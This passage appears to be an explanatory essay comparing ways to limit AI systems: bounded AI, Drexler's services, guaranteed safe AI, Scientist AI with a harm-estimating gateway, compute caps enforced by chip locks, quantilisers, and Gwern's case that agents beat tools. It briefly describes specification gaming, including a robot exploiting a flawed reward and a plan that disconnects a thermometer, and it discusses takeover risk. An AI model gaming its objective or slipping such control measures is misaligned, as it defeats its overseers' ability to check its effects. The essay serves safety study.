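The bounded AI that Mateusz describes may have large effects, but only within a chosen domain. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes general ability as a collection of separate AI services, each with its own task. Guaranteed safe AI (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) requires a proof that the AI's effects are acceptable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments cap the computation any AI may use.

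| Proposal | What it limits | Who sets the limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded AI (Mateusz) | Effects, inside and outside one domain | The developer, perhaps under rules for high-risk uses | Missing abilities, outside checks, a way to interrupt |
| AI services (Drexler) | Each service's task, resources and time | Developers and their customers | Ordinary engineering |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Effects on the world | Whoever writes the safety specification | A proof that people can audit |
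| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | Autonomy, but not knowledge | The developer | The training objective and the form of the questions |
| Computing caps (Aguirre) | Computing, and the mix of autonomy, generality and intelligence | Governments, by agreement | Law, liability and locks on chips |

One of Mateusz's examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for possible drugs and tests them on cells or on tiny organs grown in a dish. It has to understand biochemistry, but it shouldn't be good at persuading people or at copying itself to other computers. A person or an ordinary program approves each experiment. The idea works only if developers can separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones, and Mateusz rules out dangerous domains that people still understand poorly, such as AI safety research as a whole. Mateusz took some comfort from the uneven abilities of models in early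 2025, such as o1's failure to play noughts and crosses perfectly, but doubted that the unevenness would last, and those examples are now out of date.

Drexler sees less need to restrict what a system knows. A translation service can know a great deal about the world and still only translate. Some services develop other services, so the collection could eventually do anything people ask for without any one agent pursuing long-term goals. Drexler partly forecasts that AI will develop this way anyway, which would make the limits easy to enforce, but he also warns that such services could help someone build a dangerous agent.

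Guaranteed safe AI combines a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification under that model. The proof can be no better than the model. The model needed for a maximum pump speed is trivial, but the model for a rule against harming people would have to cover a great deal of medicine and human behaviour. Verifiers still leave some questions about small image networks unsettled, as the previous section described.

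A Scientist AI would have one part that generates theories to explain its data and another that uses them to estimate the probability of an answer. Its training objective would not depend on what happens in the world after it answers. Its predictions could still influence events, since a forecast that a candidate will win may change votes. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. They also want it to check agents by estimating the probability of harm before an agent acts. Software would block the action if the estimate exceeded the operator's threshold. This gateway control contains a learned model, so it protects the operator only if the estimates are good. Bengio and colleagues expect the estimates to improve with more computing, but they have published only a research plan.

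Aguirre considers AI most dangerous when it is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that only answers questions can be general and capable but passive. Under Aguirre's proposal, companies that build systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody can prove they were careless. They could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

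As a backstop, governments would limit the total computing behind any model's output to 10²⁷ operations and its running speed to 10²⁰ operations per second. By Aguirre's rough conversion, that speed takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The chips could carry locks that stop them working unless a regulator keeps renewing a licence. The regulator could also check where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back.

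### Limiting how hard a system searches

Optimisation pushes software towards the weak points of its limits, so another approach is to make it optimise less. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined an exact version of this, the quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution, for example the plans that experienced engineers would propose for the cooling plant, weighted by how often they would propose each one. It ranks the plans by how well they meet the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

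If the engineers would choose plan a with probability D(a), the quantiliser chooses it with probability at most

D(a) / q.

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected amount of any harm, including harms nobody thought to write down, rises by at most a factor of 1/q. With q = 0.01, the factor is 100. If one in a million of the engineers' plans would wreck the plant, at most one in 10,000 of the quantiliser's would. The risk gets that high only if all the disastrous plans rank in the top 1 percent.

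Suppose the engineers' plans save 10 percent of the plant's electricity on average, and the savings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

| q | Average saving | Greatest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate the engineers) | 10.0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 17.0% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 20.7% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 23.5% | 1 in 1,000 |

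Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible risk by ten and adds less to the saving than the one before.

The quantiliser also gives up the best plans. In this example, the engineers would propose a plan that saves 34 percent or more about once in a billion times. Software that maximised savings would always pick such a plan if it could find one. The 0.01-quantiliser would do so at most once in 10 million times, so it gives up about 13 percentage points of savings. The operator may be glad to avoid a plan that works by disconnecting a thermometer, but the quantiliser can't distinguish it from one that makes brilliant use of cold night air. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes a similar point about software that acts as a good person would. Such software is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

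The factor of 1/q applies to a single decision, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires two particular choices in a row, and the engineers make each of them once in 1,000 times, so the pair comes up once in a million times. If the software quantilises each choice separately with q = 0.01, it could make each one as often as once in 10 times and the pair once in 100, which is 10,000 times as often as the engineers would. The software could instead rank whole sequences of choices, which restores the factor of 100 but loses most of the benefit. If the plant needs a new plan every day and the days are independent, the top 1 percent of 100-day sequences save only 11.1 percent on average.

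Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds that quantilising gives the best guarantee when the objective may overrate a plan but can't underrate it by much. If the objective can badly underrate good plans, plain imitation or optimisation has the better guarantee. Carey also ran three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed objectives. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the real aim was to keep moving without falling, and the agent that maximised this reward fell over.

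Quantilisers beat the maximising agents on all three tasks, but they beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, where imitating the top 1 percent of 3,835 human-controlled runs worked much better than imitating all of them. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in a driving task and a pinball game.

An operator can approximate a 0.01-quantiliser by having a language model write 100 plans and keeping the best, which takes 100 times as much computing as writing one. Finding a trustworthy distribution to sample plans from is harder. *Quantilization*, a page on the LessWrong forum, describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

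### Why agents might win anyway

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the efficiency objection in detail. It compares "tool AIs", which only inform or advise people and leave every action to them, with "agent AIs", which act by themselves. Gwern argues that agents will be both more useful and more intelligent, so people who insist on tools will lose to people who use agents.

The argument starts from the premise that customers want results. Gwern points out that people want driving directions only so that they can arrive. Similarly, the operators of Google's cooling system found it too laborious to carry out the AI's advice, and the company moved to automatic control. AI companies now sell agents that write software or run errands on a computer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that the companies do so because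 users want it and it makes business sense. The premise looks right, though a customer who wants results may still accept an agent with limits.

Gwern's next premise is that people slow the work down. Suppose a job takes 54 minutes of computing and 6 minutes for a person to check the result. Software that runs ten times as fast cuts the total from 60 minutes to 11.4, so the job goes only 5.3 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast software, the job would still take 6 minutes. As the AI improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay.

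How much this matters in 2026 depends on the check. Participants in Yan's study took about eight seconds to approve or refuse an action, which hardly delays an assistant booking a trip. Reading a large program that a coding agent wrote takes far longer. When nobody is there to approve a step, as in *Unfinished-Bench*, the agent can't finish.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", human players worked with chess programs, and at first these teams were stronger than the programs alone. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Anthropic's test of permission prompts also suggests that people may add little, since an automatic check stopped many more of the dangerous commands than people did. But the automatic check is itself a limit, so the result is evidence against relying on human approval, not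 a reason to prefer an unchecked agent.

The most interesting premise is that acting makes a system more intelligent. Suppose the cooling plant overheats above some unknown load between 0 and 100 percent. A system that can choose its tests can start at 50 percent and halve the remaining range each time, locating the threshold to within 1 percentage point in seven tests. If the loads come at random, the same precision takes on the order of 100 tests. Gwern gives many examples from machine learning, such as networks that select which parts of an input to examine or how long to compute. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

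Developments since then largely support this premise. Today's reasoning models and coding agents get much of their skill from reinforcement learning. But a system can make choices while it learns without having any power over the outside world. AlphaGo could try any move because the worst result was a lost game. Drexler similarly argues that open-ended learning can develop skills for bounded tasks. A developer could therefore give a model a lot of freedom in training and very little in use.

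This separation fails when a system has to learn from its effects on the real world. Cooling plants are a partial example, because software that explores cautiously collects data with little variety. Even there, the agent that Zhan and colleagues trained only on past records reduced the cooling units' energy ratio by about a fifth.

Finally, Gwern offers a proof, described in the essay as trivial, that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose not to act, which makes it a tool. This is the earlier argument for why limits reduce performance, and it has the same gap, because training may not find the best system of either kind. Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build and can take far more computing to train. In practice, extra options can also reduce performance. GitHub found that its coding assistant did better when it was shown fewer tools.

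### Replies, and replies to the replies

Many valuable tasks need little autonomy. Mateusz mentions AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and could remove some bottlenecks in biological research without taking any action itself. Aguirre argues that such tools can deliver almost everything people want from AI. This argument is strongest for questions whose answers people can check and then use at their own pace. It is weaker for jobs with thousands of small steps, such as maintaining software, where much of the value comes from people not having to do each step themselves.

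Reliability also has a market value, though how much depends on who pays for failures. Suppose an unlimited agent would earn a company $1 million a year more than a limited one, but has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $200 million of damage to other people. If the company never has to pay for the damage, it earns $1 million a year more with the unlimited agent. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay an average of $2 million a year in damages, so it should choose the limited agent.

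But a company with only $50 million to lose can't pay more than that, so its expected payments are $500,000 a year and the unlimited agent is profitable again. Aguirre wants executives to be personally liable for similar reasons, but concedes that liability alone is the wrong way to prevent very large harms. Users also don't always choose the safer product. Some users whose agents deleted files had turned off the permission prompts because there were too many.

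A rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of ignoring it. All European trading firms must use price collars and order limits, so none loses business to another European firm by using them. Aguirre's computing caps would apply the same idea worldwide. The United States and China, at a minimum, would first have to decide independently not to build superintelligence. They and other countries would then need an agreement with strong verification, so that each could be sure its rivals were keeping to it.

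A commenter on Mateusz's essay doubted that this could last. The commenter argued that even if bounded AI is very useful, convincing the leading companies to stop there isn't enough, because many others will soon be able to build powerful AI and one of them will. The commenter added that a world sensible enough to stop at bounded AI would not be rushing ahead. The reply was that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are already in wide use, and that influencing this might be possible, though not easy.

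Technical progress makes the commenter's point harder to answer. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI improved at that rate, a system that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in five years, and many more organisations could afford it. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap or find a better measure of danger. The boundary between a tool and an agent is also hard to maintain, because a large increase in autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two.

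Aguirre's more basic reply is that the first to build an unbounded superintelligence would win nothing, because if nobody can control the system, its builder loses power along with everyone else. The efficiency objection assumes that whoever builds the stronger AI gets to use it. Governments that believed Aguirre would have a reason to hold back even if their rivals didn't. Aguirre notes that countries have chosen not to create armies of cloned soldiers. But a government that thinks control is merely difficult may still race, and attempts to stop great powers from developing a technology they strongly want have a poor record.

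### Losing performance and losing to a rival

A limit can make a system less useful without putting its user at a competitive disadvantage. A check that takes 10 milliseconds makes no practical difference to a cooling plant, but a trading firm whose orders arrive 10 milliseconds after a rival's may miss the trade. If a regulator imposes the same check on every firm, each order takes longer but the rival gains no advantage.

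Small differences can also grow. Suppose two AI companies use their own systems to develop better ones, and limits reduce one company's yearly improvement from 60 to 50 percent. The other company's system would be about 7 percent better after one year and about 91 percent better after ten. Drexler disputes that limits must slow development in this way, because people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its central loop. He also thinks that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. Aguirre, by contrast, expects that a chief executive whose competitors use faster and better AI advisers would come to approve whatever the AI recommends.

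The controlled comparisons in earlier sections measure only the loss to a single user. For example, the tests in the Chinese data centre suggest how much energy the centre failed to save by confining its agent to a few cooling units, but not whether it would lose customers to a competitor. Researchers could learn that only by following companies that compete with each other under different limits.

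There is a little evidence of this kind. In advanced chess, teams with different amounts of human involvement played each other under the same rules, and those that relied more on the program came to win. But even a slight edge is rewarded in chess, and a blunder harms nobody outside the game. Anthropic reports that teams using its automatic check complete more pull requests, which is closer to ordinary business. But those teams still worked under a limit, and finishing more changes to a program doesn't necessarily win customers.
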